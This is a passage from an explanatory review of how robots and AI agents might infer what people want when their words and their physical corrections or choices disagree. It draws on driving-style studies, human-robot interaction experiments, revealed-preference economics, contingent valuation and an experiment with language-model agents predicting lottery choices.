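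Many methods for asking don't account for unreliable answers. Lu and colleagues assume that the answer always matches what the person intends. Terashima and colleagues note that KnowNo, an influential method for deciding when a robot should ask for help, also assumes correct answers. Derner scripted the replies and notes that real ones can be partial, wrong or ambiguous.

The flight example shows how much this assumption matters. The assistant again starts by treating the two sets of weights as equally likely and asks Alice whether she would rather save time or money.

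| How Alice answers | What the assistant assumes | Average score | Change from not asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always truthfully | She is truthful | −18 | +17 |
| Truthfully 80% of the time | She is right 80% of the time | −29.1 | +5.9 |
| Always "time" | Her answer means nothing | −35 | 0 |
| Always "time" | She is truthful | −50 | −15 |

If one answer in five is wrong, the question loses about two-thirds of its value, even when the assistant knows the error rate. If Alice always says "time" and the assistant believes her, it does worse than if it had never asked, and it ends up more confident because her answer seems to settle the matter.

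A robot can reduce this risk by asking about something it can check. "Is the laptop shut?" is better than "Do you still care about the laptop?" because the robot can compare the answer with its camera image. Alice's lunch offers nothing similar to check. The robot could make dough and let her choose, but it would only learn another of her choices, which may be no more reliable than her words.

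## What have experiments with people and robots found?

Alice is choosing a lunch she will eat herself, but many robots learn from less direct evidence. They watch how a person does a task and assume the person wants the robot to do it the same way. Driving is a good way to test this assumption, because most drivers already have a style that a car could copy.

### Do people want a car that drives as they do?

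In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (2017), Basu, Yang and colleagues had 15 students drive a simulated 9.6-mile route as they would on real roads. On a later day, the students rode as passengers through four of the same traffic situations, such as changing lanes behind a slowing car. They rode through each situation in four driving styles: their own, another participant's, an aggressive one and a defensive one. Nobody told the students that one of the styles was their own. The researchers also changed the scenery and smoothed the steering, because people in a pilot study had recognised their own struggles with the simulator's controls.

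The students rated each ride on comfort, safety, how much they would like it for everyday use and how closely it resembled their own driving. The researchers separately scored how defensive each style was, using measurements such as the distance to the car in front and the speed of turns.

On average, the students preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own. Yet in each situation, between 80% and 93% of them preferred the ride they thought was most like their own driving, and 46% to 67% misidentified their own style. In defensiveness, the style they thought was their own correlated at 0.86 with the style they preferred, but at only 0.40 with their actual driving. One student complained that a car had left more room than they would have, although it was exactly replaying that student's own driving.

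The evidence that the students preferred a more defensive style than their own is weaker than it first appears. Six of the 15 never preferred a style other than their own. The difference between their own style and the one they preferred was significant in only two of the four situations, and in one of the others they chose, on average, a more aggressive style than their own. The statistical test treated each student's choices in different situations as independent, so it in effect counted 15 people as about 60. The students could choose among only four styles, so the study didn't find the style they would have liked best.

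The correlation of 0.86 has two possible explanations. People may want a car to drive the way they believe they drive, or they may enjoy a ride for other reasons and then assume that it resembles their own driving. The students gave both ratings in the same interview, so the results don't show which explanation is right.

More data won't correct a car that copies its driver if the driver wants something different as a passenger. Suppose a car considers two kinds of owner, one who wants a small gap to the car ahead and one who wants a large gap. Each gets 0.5 more reward from the gap they prefer. The actual owner keeps a small gap when driving but wants a large one as a passenger. Under the noisily rational model with β = 1, each demonstration multiplies the odds that the owner wants a small gap by 1.65. If the car starts at even odds, it assigns 99% probability to the wrong answer after ten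 demonstrations. Halving β would only double the number of demonstrations this takes. The error persists because the model assumes people depart from what they want at random, while this owner departs from it in the same direction every time.

Spoken instructions may not help either. If the owner says "Drive the way I do", the instruction matches the demonstrations, and the car will follow other cars too closely. When the owner then presses the brake, the correction appears to contradict everything the car has learned, although it is the best evidence of what the owner wants as a passenger.

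### What people say about their driving

*Should Self-Driving Cars Mimic Human Driving Behaviors?* (Craig and Nojoumian, 2021) surveyed 352 people about how they drive and how they would want a self-driving car to drive. Cautious answers scored 0, moderate ones 0.5, and aggressive ones, such as typically driving more than 5 mph over the limit on a highway, scored 1. The average was 0.48 for people's own driving and 0.38 for the car they wanted. Men wanted a more aggressive car than women did (0.44 compared with 0.34). Among people who said they trusted AI or self-driving cars, the difference between their own driving and the car they wanted was not statistically significant. They may want a car that drives as they do, or there may have been too few of them to detect a small difference.

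The survey relied entirely on self-report, so it compares what people say they want with how they say they drive. In *Self-Perception Versus Objective Driving Behavior*, Haselberger, Schick and Müller (2024) compared such self-reports with measurements from 62 people driving a real car. Answers to a driving-style questionnaire correlated only modestly with how people drove, mainly with how sharply they accelerated. If the people in the survey drive more aggressively than they think, a direct copy of their driving would be even further from what they want than the survey scores suggest.

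The survey's results also differ partly from those of the simulator study. Survey respondents wanted a car that was more cautious than the driver they described, whereas most of the students preferred the style they believed was theirs. The limited choice of rides may explain the difference, because a student who wanted a car slightly more careful than themselves might still have picked the same ride as both their favourite and the closest to their own style.

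### Have later studies found the same?

Two newer simulator studies also suggest a preference for caution. Saljoqi, Orsini and colleagues (2025), in *From Manual to Automated Driving*, found that 28 drivers generally wanted cruise control to keep a larger gap than they kept themselves, although this depended on their driving style. In *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Shah, Weber and Luedtke, 2026), 14 people drove manually and then adjusted an automated car until they were comfortable. The automated driving was slower and smoother than their own, with larger gaps and less drifting within the lane. Some of these differences may come from the software, since participants could adjust following distance and acceleration but not lane position.

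*Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues, 2024) is the closest test of copying a person's own driving style. In a moving simulator, 32 people rode along rural roads with four steering styles, including an exact replay of their own.

| Steering style | Satisfaction (out of 10) | Comfort (out of 10) | Trust (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
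| Passive, moving away from oncoming traffic | 8.34 | 8.40 | 3.95 |
| Always in the centre of the lane | 7.94 | 7.92 | 3.89 |
| Replay of the person's own driving | 6.96 | 7.06 | 3.55 |
| Sporty | 5.73 | 5.80 | 3.04 |

Only 18% of participants clearly recognised the replay as their own driving, and 23% saw no similarity. An exact replay repeats a driver's small steering errors as well as their style, so the low ratings may partly reflect those errors.

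None of these three studies repeated the comparison between the driving style people liked and the style they believed was their own. There is now reasonable evidence that people often want a car to drive more cautiously than they do, but much less evidence that they want the style they believe is their own. Earlier research on whether people prefer their own style had also produced conflicting results.

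In *Drive My Way*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a driving model on several people's habits and found that others could recognise each driver's style in the result. A driver may not choose to ride in a car that copies their style, though. The model also accepts spoken-style instructions, so a driver could ask for more caution than their habits suggest. In the user study, evaluators noticed larger safety margins when the instruction was conservative.

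### Learning from drivers who take over

A car can also learn from the times its driver overrides it. This avoids one weakness of copying, because the driver is reacting to automated driving. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 43 people, using a cruise control that slows down for bends and speed limits. Participants could override it with the pedals or change its set speed with a lever.

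After each drive, the software adjusted the speed planned for each stretch of road. It was designed on the assumption that people press a pedal too late and too hard, so it extended the speed change back to slightly before the press and averaged the driver's speed with the planned speed. If the planned speed was 80 km/h and the driver accelerated to 90, the next planned speed would be about 85.

Average satisfaction rose from 3.69 to 4.27 out of 5, and the share of time drivers spent overriding the system fell from 55% to 23%. Everyone tried the ordinary version first, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

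The software also learned from accidental presses, and participants found the results difficult and irritating to undo, partly because averaging reduces the effect of deliberate corrections as well as accidental presses. If an accidental press raises the planned speed from 80 to 85, braking back to 80 on the next drive lowers it only to 82.5, and doing so again lowers it to 81.25.

Participants in the study could not give the car spoken instructions, but an explicit setting still conflicted with their physical corrections. The display could show a set speed of 70 km/h while the car drove faster or slower because of earlier pedal presses. Many participants wanted an explanation, such as an icon or a short message. Several preferred the speeds chosen by the learning system but were more satisfied overall with the ordinary one, mainly because the learning system did not explain the difference.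 A robot that lets touch override an instruction should therefore tell the person when it does so.

### How people divide the work between speech, gesture and touch

Drivers had only pedals and a lever. When people can choose their channel, they often use different ones for different parts of a task.

For *Towards Fluent Interaction with Cyber-Physical Architecture* (2026), Gonzalez, Guo and colleagues built a robotic wall with three columns that can bend outwards to form shelves. Twelve people had to get the wall to form shelves at particular heights, place blocks on them and then flatten the wall again. They thought the wall could see, hear and feel them, but a hidden researcher was controlling it and sometimes made deliberate mistakes. Participants could use any channel at the beginning and end of the study. In between, they used only their voice in one stage and only their hands in another.

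The researchers recorded 848 vocalizations, 755 gestures and 724 touches. People used touch more to summon and dismiss shelves than to adjust shelf height, for which they used voice, gesture and touch more evenly. By the end, eight of the 12 people were mixing speech with physical actions, including four who had started without speaking.

When participants could choose freely, they combined speech with a gesture 210 times but with a touch only 41 times. If people treat robot arms the same way, a robot will seldom receive an instruction and a push at the same time. More often, it will have to compare a push with something the person said earlier, and their situation may have changed since then.

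In the voice-only stage, participants didn't specify the column in 38% of requests for a new shelf and 70% of requests to adjust one. Gestures could be just as ambiguous. Participants held out an arm with the palm facing the wall to mean four different things: stop, retract the empty shelf, make a shelf here, or raise that shelf to this height. The researcher at the controls could tell these apart because they knew the task and what had just happened. Without that knowledge, a robot might mistake "stop" for "raise that shelf" and wrongly conclude that the gesture contradicted the person's words.

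People also chose how to communicate for reasons unrelated to what they wanted. One participant avoided touching the wall because they doubted it was stable, and another liked being able to speak when their hands were busy. In *IntenBot* (2026), pointing and looking let people give a robot shorter spoken commands, but one participant said using so few words made them doubt the system even when it had understood.

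*Walk Along* (Zhang, van der Linden and colleagues, 2025) compared speech and gesture in a larger experiment. In it, 218 people, nearly all engineering students, guided a four-legged robot called Spot around a winding course. Each person used voice and hand gestures, both while standing still and while walking with the robot. Most participants (71%) preferred voice, and the other 29% preferred gesture. Gesture may have been less popular partly because participants had to hold each one for at least two seconds before the software recognised it.

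People who gestured to the robot Spot while standing still confused left and right about once in every five runs, compared with about once in 30 when they walked with it. Most of these mistakes happened when Spot was facing them, so that their left was its right. If someone says "left" and gestures right, a robot should therefore check which way they are facing before it infers that they have changed their mind. Pushing the robot avoids this mistake because the robot moves in the same direction as the person's hand. But people can't push a robot that is out of reach, and *HINT-Blimp* participants had to walk to the blimp to correct an ambiguous push.

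People using voice more often repeated a command by mistake, sometimes because Spot hadn't responded immediately. A robot that treats each repetition as new evidence would conclude that they felt strongly about the instruction, when they may only have thought it hadn't heard them.

### When a robot's speech and gaze disagree

*Speech and Gaze Conflicts in Collaborative Human-Robot Interactions* (Admoni, Datsikas and Scassellati, 2014) describes an experiment in which the robot, not the person, deliberately gave conflicting signals. A small robot sat behind nine blocks in three coloured zones. A computer voice gave instructions such as "Please pick the cube in the green zone", and the robot looked at the right block, looked at a wrong one or didn't move. The researchers measured how quickly 22 people pressed the button for a block, then repeated the experiment with nine people and a human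 actor in place of the robot.

| Where the robot or actor looked | Average response with the robot | Average response with the actor |
|---|---|---|
| At the block the voice named | 4.57 seconds | 4.43 seconds |
| At a different block | 4.81 seconds | 4.57 seconds |
| Straight ahead | 4.83 seconds | 4.62 seconds |

In one experiment, people followed a robot's spoken instructions on 99.7% of trials, even though its gaze contradicted its words on a third of trials. A helpful glance made people faster, but a misleading one made them no slower than no glance. The result may depend on the task, since an earlier study that asked people to judge a robot's statements on video found that misleading gaze did slow them down.

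This result is only indirect evidence about mixed signals from people. It shows how people interpret a robot that gives complete instructions but whose gaze may be faulty, not that a robot should put a person's words first. Pushing a robot arm across a table also takes effort, unlike glancing at the wrong block.

### The missing experiment

Few studies seem to have directly tested people whose words contradict what they physically do to a robot. Participants in the JACO2 studies corrected the robot without giving it instructions, and those in the blimp trials used speech and pushes to convey the same goal. The QuickLAP driving study reported only one contradiction, which was unplanned. Research on feeding robots and exoskeletons may contain other examples, since users are often in physical contact with them.

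A direct test could use the coffee robot. Every participant would first say "Keep the coffee away from my laptop", and the researchers would pay them according to a known scoring rule that made this good advice. The researchers would then give each participant a randomly chosen reason to push the cup across the laptop and hide that reason from the robot.

| Reason for the push | How researchers could create it | Correct route next time |
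|---|---|---|
| Change of mind | Tell the person partway through that only speed now earns money | Across |
| Hidden obstacle | Temporarily block the long route where the robot's camera can't see | Round |
| Incomplete words | Shut the laptop and charge for spills only when it is open | Round only if the laptop is open |
| Clumsy push | Pay for a lower cup, but fit a handle that turns downward pushes sideways | Round, with the cup lower |

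Different groups would use robots that follow the words, follow the push, combine the two or ask a question. The researchers could measure how much reward each robot lost during the push and on the next trip. A control group whose words and pushes agreed would show whether a method that handles conflicts well does worse when there is no conflict. The researchers could also test whether the force, length or timing of a push can be used to tell why the person pushed.

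Researchers would still need to observe people at home to learn how often a push is clumsy and how often it reflects a change of mind. Suppose the experiment found that 50% of clumsy pushes are very short, compared with 10% of pushes after a change of mind. If the two reasons were equally common at home, a very short push would have an 83% chance of being clumsy. If changes of mind were four times as common as clumsiness, the chance would be only 56%, and the robot would have more reason to ask.

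Payments couldn't reproduce temptation, because the scoring rule determines what counts as good for the participant. To study temptation, researchers would need people with their own goals, such as someone who tells a serving robot in the morning to keep the biscuits out of reach, then pulls its arm towards the biscuits in the afternoon.

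## Do choices show what people want better than statements do?

Anyone studying the person with the biscuits would have to decide whether to count the wish they stated in the morning or the one they acted on in the afternoon. Economists have argued over a version of this problem involving shoppers since the 1930s.

### Building preferences from purchases

In 1938, Paul Samuelson proposed that economists stop explaining purchases by utility, the satisfaction goods were supposed to bring, because nobody could measure it. He replaced it with a test of consistency now known as the weak axiom of revealed preference. A person fails the test if they buy one basket of goods when they could have afforded another, but on a different occasion buy the second when they could have afforded the first.

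Suppose basket A holds four coffees and two cakes, and basket B holds two coffees and four cakes.

| | Price of a coffee | Price of a cake | Cost of A | Cost of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $1 | $2 | $8 | $10 |
| Tuesday | $2 | $1 | $10 | $8 |

A shopper with $10 a day buys basket B on Monday and basket A on Tuesday. They could have bought either basket on either day, so Monday's purchase reveals a preference for B over A, and Tuesday's reveals a preference for A over B. The shopper has broken the axiom, because no ranking puts each basket above the other.

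Suppose a shopper with $8 a day can afford basket A but not B on Monday, and B but not A on Tuesday. Buying A on Monday and B on Tuesday doesn't break the axiom, because the shopper never had a choice between the two. Similarly, a push across the laptop doesn't show that the person prefers that route if something blocks the way around it.

*The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) recounts how Hendrik Houthakker extended the test in 1950 and how Sydney Afriat showed in 1967 how to construct a utility function from a finite list of purchases. Economists now fit such a function to observed choices and use it to predict others. A robot does much the same when it learns feature weights from a person's pushes at one table and applies them at the next.

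Samuelson had the more radical aim of defining preferences by choices and leaving mental states out of economics altogether. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists have largely not taken that step. Beck separates Samuelson's idea from the claim that choices are the only evidence economists should use. The coffee robot example raises a milder question about evidence: whether a push should count for more than a sentence.

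### Why economists trust choices

Choices can be observed, and they usually require giving something up. In *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice*, Stafford imagines someone who goes on about composers and concertos while their Spotify account shows 847 hours of Taylor Swift in the past year. This person gave up nothing by talking about concertos, and may have impressed the listener, but spent 847 hours on Taylor Swift that could have gone to concertos.

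By this reasoning, a push is better evidence of what a person wants than a remark is. Holding a stiff robot arm off its path takes effort, and few people would do it for no reason. A choice also doesn't require the person to put anything into words. Someone who has never thought about how many seconds of delay they would accept to keep a keyboard safe can still show a robot roughly what their limit is.

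But a choice that takes money or effort shows only that the person wanted something enough to spend it. A child may have been using the Spotify account. The coffee drinker who shoves the robot's arm hard clearly wants it to move, but the force of the shove doesn't show whether they care about the route, the cup or their sleeve.

### Can one ranking describe a person?

Amartya Sen made two influential attacks on revealed preference. In the first, *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973), he pointed out that the method only makes sense if choices reveal something beneath them. Economists who use it therefore still rely on underlying preferences, and their assumption that choices are a good guide to those preferences can be wrong.

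Sen's example of the last apple shows one way that inferring preferences from choices can fail. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* describes a polite guest who may leave the last apple in the bowl but take one if there are two. The guest chooses nothing over an apple in the first case and an apple over nothing in the second. This violates the weak axiom of revealed preference, even though the guest is being reasonable. An economist can restore consistency by treating "an apple" and "the last apple" as different options, but only after learning about the guest's manners, which the choices alone don't reveal.

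The second attack was on economists' common practice of using one ranking to describe a person's interests, their view of what should happen and their actual choices. Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, wrote that someone with no use for such distinctions "must be a bit of a fool". He distinguished sympathy, where someone else's suffering makes a person feel worse, from commitment, where the person acts to stop it because they think it is wrong, even if doing so leaves them worse off. When people act from commitment, their choices may not match their interests.

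Suppose the coffee drinker pushes the arm the long way round because the laptop belongs to a colleague. They get their coffee later and gain nothing. A robot designed only to predict the next push can ignore the motive, but one designed to make its owner better off has to consider it. That robot also needs to know the motive to decide what to do once the colleague has gone home.

Sen also thought it odd that people who insisted on studying behaviour ignored speech, since talking and answering questionnaires are behaviour too. Jeon and colleagues' robot likewise treats an instruction as a choice.

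### A choice depends on what the person believes

The philosopher Daniel Hausman objects that choices reveal preferences only to someone who knows what the chooser believes. In *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, he gives the example of Romeo, who takes poison because he thinks Juliet is dead. She has only taken a sleeping potion, so he could have eloped with her. The obvious explanation is that he wanted to elope and didn't know he could, but if choices define preferences, he preferred death to eloping with her.

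Hausman also points out that people have preferences about things they never get to choose. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Darcy can't choose whether Elizabeth accepts his proposal, but no one could explain why he proposes without knowing which answer he wants. Hausman argues that defining preference as what people would choose if they could gives up the theory's main attraction, because nobody can observe a choice that never happens. Predicting such a choice also requires knowing what the person believes. Hausman imagines giving King Charles a blue button that keeps the United States in NATO and a red one that takes it out. Even someone who knew which outcome the King wanted couldn't predict which button he would press without knowing what he thought the buttons did.

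People push a robot arm because of what they think the push will do, and they can be wrong.

Suppose the robot again starts by assigning equal probability to the person being careful or hurried, with β = 1. A push will send the cup low across the keyboard, but the person may believe the arm will lift it high over the laptop. That imagined route would take the shortest path and keep the cup as far from the laptop as the long route does. For the careful person, it has a reward of 2.5, compared with 2 for going round.

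| What the person thinks a push will do | Chance that a careful person pushes | Chance that a hurried person pushes | Robot's belief that they are careful, after the push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the cup low across the keyboard | 27% | 73% | 27% |
| Lift the cup high over the laptop | 62% | 73% | 46% |
| Either, with equal probability | 45% | 73% | 38% |

If the person expects the high route, the push is almost no evidence of whether they care about the laptop. A robot that wrongly assumes the person knows what it will do treats the same push as fairly strong evidence that they don't care about it. The mistake is most likely early on, when people are still learning how the robot reacts, and after a software update changes the reaction.

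Hausman considers one reply that defenders of revealed preference could make. Economists could give up the ordinary meaning of "preference" and use a technical term, preference*, that refers only to the pattern in a person's choices. Romeo then has a preference* for death, and no future choices of his will contradict it. Hausman answers that economists don't use this concept. To explain why shares in private prisons rose when Donald Trump was elected, for example, they have to mention what investors believed would happen to the prisons.

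Thoma (2020) makes a smaller concession in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, letting beliefs affect how the options are described while still treating preferences as patterns of choice. Beck gives the case of Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi thinking it is avocado cream. On Thoma's approach, an economist should describe Sam as choosing avocado cream. This gives the right prediction for Sam's next meal, but someone has to find out what Sam thought was on the spoon, and they can't do that by watching the choice.

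A further objection is that preferences can't explain choices if "preference" is just another name for choice. In *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, Vredenburgh (2020) replies that a theory can explain by unifying what it describes, without identifying causes. In *Sen's criticism of revealed preference theory and its 'neo-samuelsonian critique'*, Hédoin examines modern defenders who think Sen's criticisms don't harm their version of the theory. In *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, Hausman (2000) recommended abandoning the term "revealed preference" because it was unclear.

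The defenders may well be right about what economists need. Thoma's *Reply to Hausman* (2023) suggests first describing the pattern in someone's choices and then asking what mental states best explain it. An economist who wants to forecast coffee sales can stop after the first step. The robot can usefully follow the same order, but it needs the second step to choose its route next time, because the seven explanations for the push all produce the same movement and differ in what the person believed, intended or wanted.

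### When consistent choices still mislead

Even a person with accurate beliefs may choose something that doesn't serve them. In *How are Preferences Revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) distinguish revealed preferences from normative preferences, which reflect a person's actual interests. They list five conditions that make the two more likely to differ: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, third-party marketing, and choices between now and later.

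In a well-known example of passive choice, a large American company began enrolling new employees in its retirement savings plan unless they opted out. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea reported in 2001 that participation was 86%, compared with 49% among similar employees who had needed to sign up. Anyone who treated these decisions as revealed preferences would have to conclude that changing the default had changed how much people wanted to save for old age.

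Robots constantly present people with passive choices. Each time the arm starts to go around the laptop and the person doesn't stop it, they have in a sense chosen that route, but they may just have been reading. A new owner's choices may also be a poor guide to what they want, because they have little experience with the robot. The same is true of a choice between coffee now and a safe keyboard later, since people may choose badly when the consequences are delayed, as when they buy a gym membership and rarely use it.

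Beshears and colleagues list six approaches that together can help identify normative preferences. Each has a plausible counterpart for a robot.

| Approach | What an economist looks at | What a robot could do |
|---|---|---|
| Structural estimation | A model of choice that includes people's errors | Estimate the person's errors along with their feature weights |
| Active decisions | Choices made when there is no default | Stop before the laptop until the person picks a route |
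| Asymptotic choice | Choices made after long experience | Trust pushes more after the person has used the robot for weeks |
| Aggregated revealed preferences | Choices combined across many people | Start from what most owners do |
| Reported preferences | What people say they want | Use the instruction |
| Informed preferences | Choices made by people who know the consequences | Show the planned path before the person pushes |

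Reported preferences are statements, so economists trying to correct for misleading choices ended up consulting what people say. Aggregation is the least suitable of the six for the coffee robot because, although it can cancel out random slips, it also cancels out anything unusual about this owner.

In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel tried to work out, without relying on normative preferences, what an economist can say about someone's welfare when the person's choices depend on circumstances that shouldn't matter, such as which option is the default. Under their cautious rule, one option counts as better than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available, whatever the circumstances.

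Suppose the coffee drinker accepts whichever route the robot starts on, round the laptop or across it. But whenever the robot leaves the cup on the counter, they get up and pull the arm towards them. Under Bernheim and Rangel's rule, delivering the coffee by either route is better than leaving it on the counter, but the rule doesn't rank the two routes. A robot that followed it would bring the coffee but would need some other basis for choosing a route.

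The more a person's choices vary, the less we can conclude from the rule. Bernheim and Rangel therefore allow economists to set aside choices that people made under a clear misunderstanding. They mention American visitors to Britain who look left, see an empty road and step in front of a car coming from the right. This doesn't show that the visitors wanted to be run over. For the same reason, a robot could ignore a push by someone who couldn't see the laptop, but it would need evidence other than the push that they couldn't see it.

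People disagree about how far to take this kind of correction. Behavioural welfare economics tries to judge people's welfare while allowing for their mistakes. In a reply to Hausman, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden argue that much of this work assumes that a person who made no errors would have coherent preferences. They compare this to imagining a rational agent living inside "an error-prone psychological shell". If the coffee drinker accepts either route, they may have no preference between the two, rather than being mistaken about which one they prefer. In that case, a robot could not find their preference by searching longer.

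### Do people pay what they say they would?

Statements can also mislead, and economists have a good deal of evidence that people overstate what they would pay for things. In the standard experiment, researchers ask some people what they would pay for something and ask others to actually pay for it. The difference between the two amounts is called hypothetical bias.

In 2001, John List and Craig Gallet combined the results of 29 studies that compared what people said they would pay with what they actually paid. On average, people overstated the amount by a factor of about three. The gap was smaller for things buyers could keep for themselves than for public goods, such as a protected forest.

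Later estimates were lower. James Murphy and colleagues (2005), in *A Meta-analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, included only studies that used the same method to obtain the hypothetical and the real payments. In 83 comparisons, the median ratio of hypothetical to real payments was 1.35. The average was 2.6 because people overstated enormously in a few studies. Jonas Schmidt and Tammo Bijmolt found in a 2020 meta-analysis that people overstated what they would pay for consumer goods by only about 21%.

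Whether the factor is three or 1.35 matters for a robot that takes people's stated priorities at face value. With a weight of 1 on directness, going round the laptop is better when the weight on clearance is above 0.5. If people state three times their true weight on clearance, everyone whose true weight is between about 0.17 and 0.5 will get the long route without wanting it. If they state 1.35 times their true weight, this happens only to those whose true weight is between 0.37 and 0.5.

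The bias may also have more to do with the lack of consequences than with speech. People in these studies who named a high price knew they wouldn't have to pay it. The coffee drinker who says "Keep the coffee away from my laptop" does face a consequence, because the robot obeys and the coffee takes longer. Hypothetical bias is therefore a better reason to distrust answers to a setup questionnaire ("How important is it to protect your electronics?") than to distrust an instruction that the robot is about to carry out.

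### The dispute over contingent valuation

Sometimes there are no choices to observe. In 1989, the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska. Many Americans who would never visit that coast, and so would never spend money on it, still cared about the spill. To estimate how much, Alaska hired Richard Carson and colleagues to run a contingent valuation survey, in which people say what they would pay for something that nobody sells. The median household was willing to pay about $31 to prevent another such spill. Multiplied across the country, this came to $2.8 billion.

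Exxon funded research by critics of the method. In the best-known study, William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups what they would pay to save migrating birds from dying in oil ponds. People offered an average of $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. In *Contingent Valuation: Is Some Number Better than No Number?* (1994), the economists Peter Diamond and Jerry Hausman drew on results like these to argue that respondents were expressing approval of a good cause and had no stable value for the birds. If so, there was no preference of that kind for the survey to measure, accurately or not.

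The American government asked a panel led by two Nobel laureates, Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow, whether courts could use such surveys. In 1993, the panel concluded that the surveys could be reliable enough to serve as a starting point for assessing damages if researchers followed strict rules. Researchers should interview people in person, describe the programme and its cost in detail, ask how people would vote on it, remind them what else they could buy with the money, and check that people would pay more to prevent more damage.

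Michael Hanemann, who had worked on the Alaska survey, defended the method in 1994 and pointed out problems with the bird study. The interviewers had stopped people in shopping malls. They had also described the three numbers of birds as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the population, so respondents may have reasonably thought the differences were trivial. In 1996, Carson and colleagues compared 616 cases in which researchers had estimated the value of the same thing from surveys and from behaviour, such as how far people travelled to visit a lake. The survey values were on average 0.89 times the behavioural ones, so people weren't generally overstating. Neither side has persuaded the other, and in 2012 Jerry Hausman published a second critique subtitled *From Dubious to Hopeless*.

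Carson and colleagues' comparison covers only places that people use, so it can't check the surveys where they matter most, among people who will never go to Alaska. The critics' doubts about those people's answers are serious, but ignoring the answers would in effect assume that they place no value on Alaska, which is almost certainly wrong.

A household robot's evidence has the same gap. It will carry cups past the laptop when the owner is out or in another room and can't push the robot. It can generalise from pushes the owner made while at home, but if they care about something that never came up then, such as not waking a baby, only words can convey it in advance. The bird study also suggests asking people to choose between options rather than give a number, since people who can't give a sensible price for 200,000 birds may still be quite clear that they would vote to save them. The robot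 could therefore ask which of two routes the owner would accept, which they can answer even if they can't put a number on how much the laptop matters.

### Testing words against choices with AI agents

Most studies of hypothetical bias compare the amount people say they would pay with the amount they actually pay. A newer experiment, *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026), comes closer to the robot's problem because participants had to tell a machine what they wanted in their own words. The 267 American adults chose between lotteries and wrote instructions for an AI agent that would later choose for them.

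In the first part, each participant chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. They could see each lottery's average payment, variability, and best and worst outcomes. They then wrote a prompt describing how they liked to choose. They could still see their earlier choices and had at least a minute to think. Ellis and Huang gave the 13 choices to one agent and the prompt to another, both running on Claude Opus 4.5. In the second part, participants chose from 13 new pairs, and each agent predicted what they would pick.

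People had good reason to take the study seriously because their bonus came from one randomly drawn lottery, which either they or one of the agents had chosen. Ellis and Huang excluded 23 people who had pasted text into their prompts and six whose prompts were uninformative, such as "select A".

| Type of decision | Agent given the choices | Agent given the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, with one lottery clearly better | 99% | 95% |
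| Hard, with lotteries close in value | 69% | 66% |
| Designed to produce inconsistent choices | 70% | 66% |
| All | 74% | 71% |

Choices predicted people's decisions better than the prompt did, but by less than half a decision in every 13. An agent with no information about the person was already right 65% of the time, because most people prefer the same lottery in the easier cases. The prompt added six percentage points to that, and the choices added nine. Two hard decisions were enough to match the prompt, as were two designed to produce inconsistency. Two easy ones raised accuracy only to 68%, because nearly everyone makes them the same way.

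Much the same should hold for pushes. A robot learns little about its owner from a push that stops the cup from hitting a wall, because anyone would have made it. It could learn as much from a push that trades off the laptop's safety against a few seconds' delay as from a paragraph of instructions.

To find out why the prompts did worse, Ellis and Huang then gave Claude each person's 13 choices and the instructions that person had received, and asked it to write the prompt. An agent using these AI-written prompts was right 73% of the time, nearly closing the gap. The human prompts averaged 239 characters and the AI-written ones 1,546. People tended to use words like "highest" and "chance", while Claude wrote more about expected value. A written prompt can therefore convey almost everything that the choices did, but many people's prompts didn't. Claude had seen the choices, however, so the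 result doesn't show that it could have improved a person's prompt without them.

People's difficulty may also be specific to describing risk without prompts. Participants in Morris and colleagues' housing study could report quite accurately how much weight they gave each attribute when they had a list of attributes. A robot that asks its owner to rank clearance, speed and tilt might get better information than one that waits for a general instruction. The lottery experiment did not test this kind of prompting.

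Choices had the advantage mainly among people whose choices were hardest to fit into a single formula. Suppose someone prefers a sure prize to an 80% chance of a larger one. Under expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, dividing both chances by four shouldn't change their preference. Yet many people then prefer a 20% chance of the larger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller one. Ellis and Huang checked for four reversals of this general kind. The two agents did about equally well among people who showed none. With each reversal, accuracy fell by 4.1 points for the prompt-based agent and 2.6 points for the choice-based agent. Ellis and Huang suggest that these people have more complicated preferences, which they can act on but can't describe.

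The agent based on people's choices worked better for 46% of them, the one based on the prompt worked better for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. When people had to hand their decisions to one of the agents, 56% of those for whom it made a difference picked the better one, which is not reliably better than chance. Most had picked the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, so the problem was their expectations. A robot therefore shouldn't settle the matter by asking its owner whether to go by what they say or what they do.

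Ellis and Huang also built an agent that received both the prompt and the choices, and measured how often it followed the prompt when the two pointed to different lotteries. Claude did so 67% of the time, compared with 49% for GPT-5.4, which had otherwise produced similar results. Ellis and Huang suspect that the difference comes from training, since Anthropic's methods put more emphasis on a user's stated goals, but they didn't test this. A robot could therefore resolve the same conflict differently after its maker switches language models.

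The published figures also let us estimate how often each source was right in those conflicts. There were only two lotteries to choose from, so one agent had to be right whenever the two disagreed. With Claude, they disagreed on 25% of decisions, and the choice-based agent was ahead by about 3.4 points overall, so it must have been right in about 57% of the conflicts and the prompt-based agent in about 43%. By this measure, Claude leaned toward the source that was right less often. But 57% is a weak basis for a robot to always follow choices when they conflict with statements.

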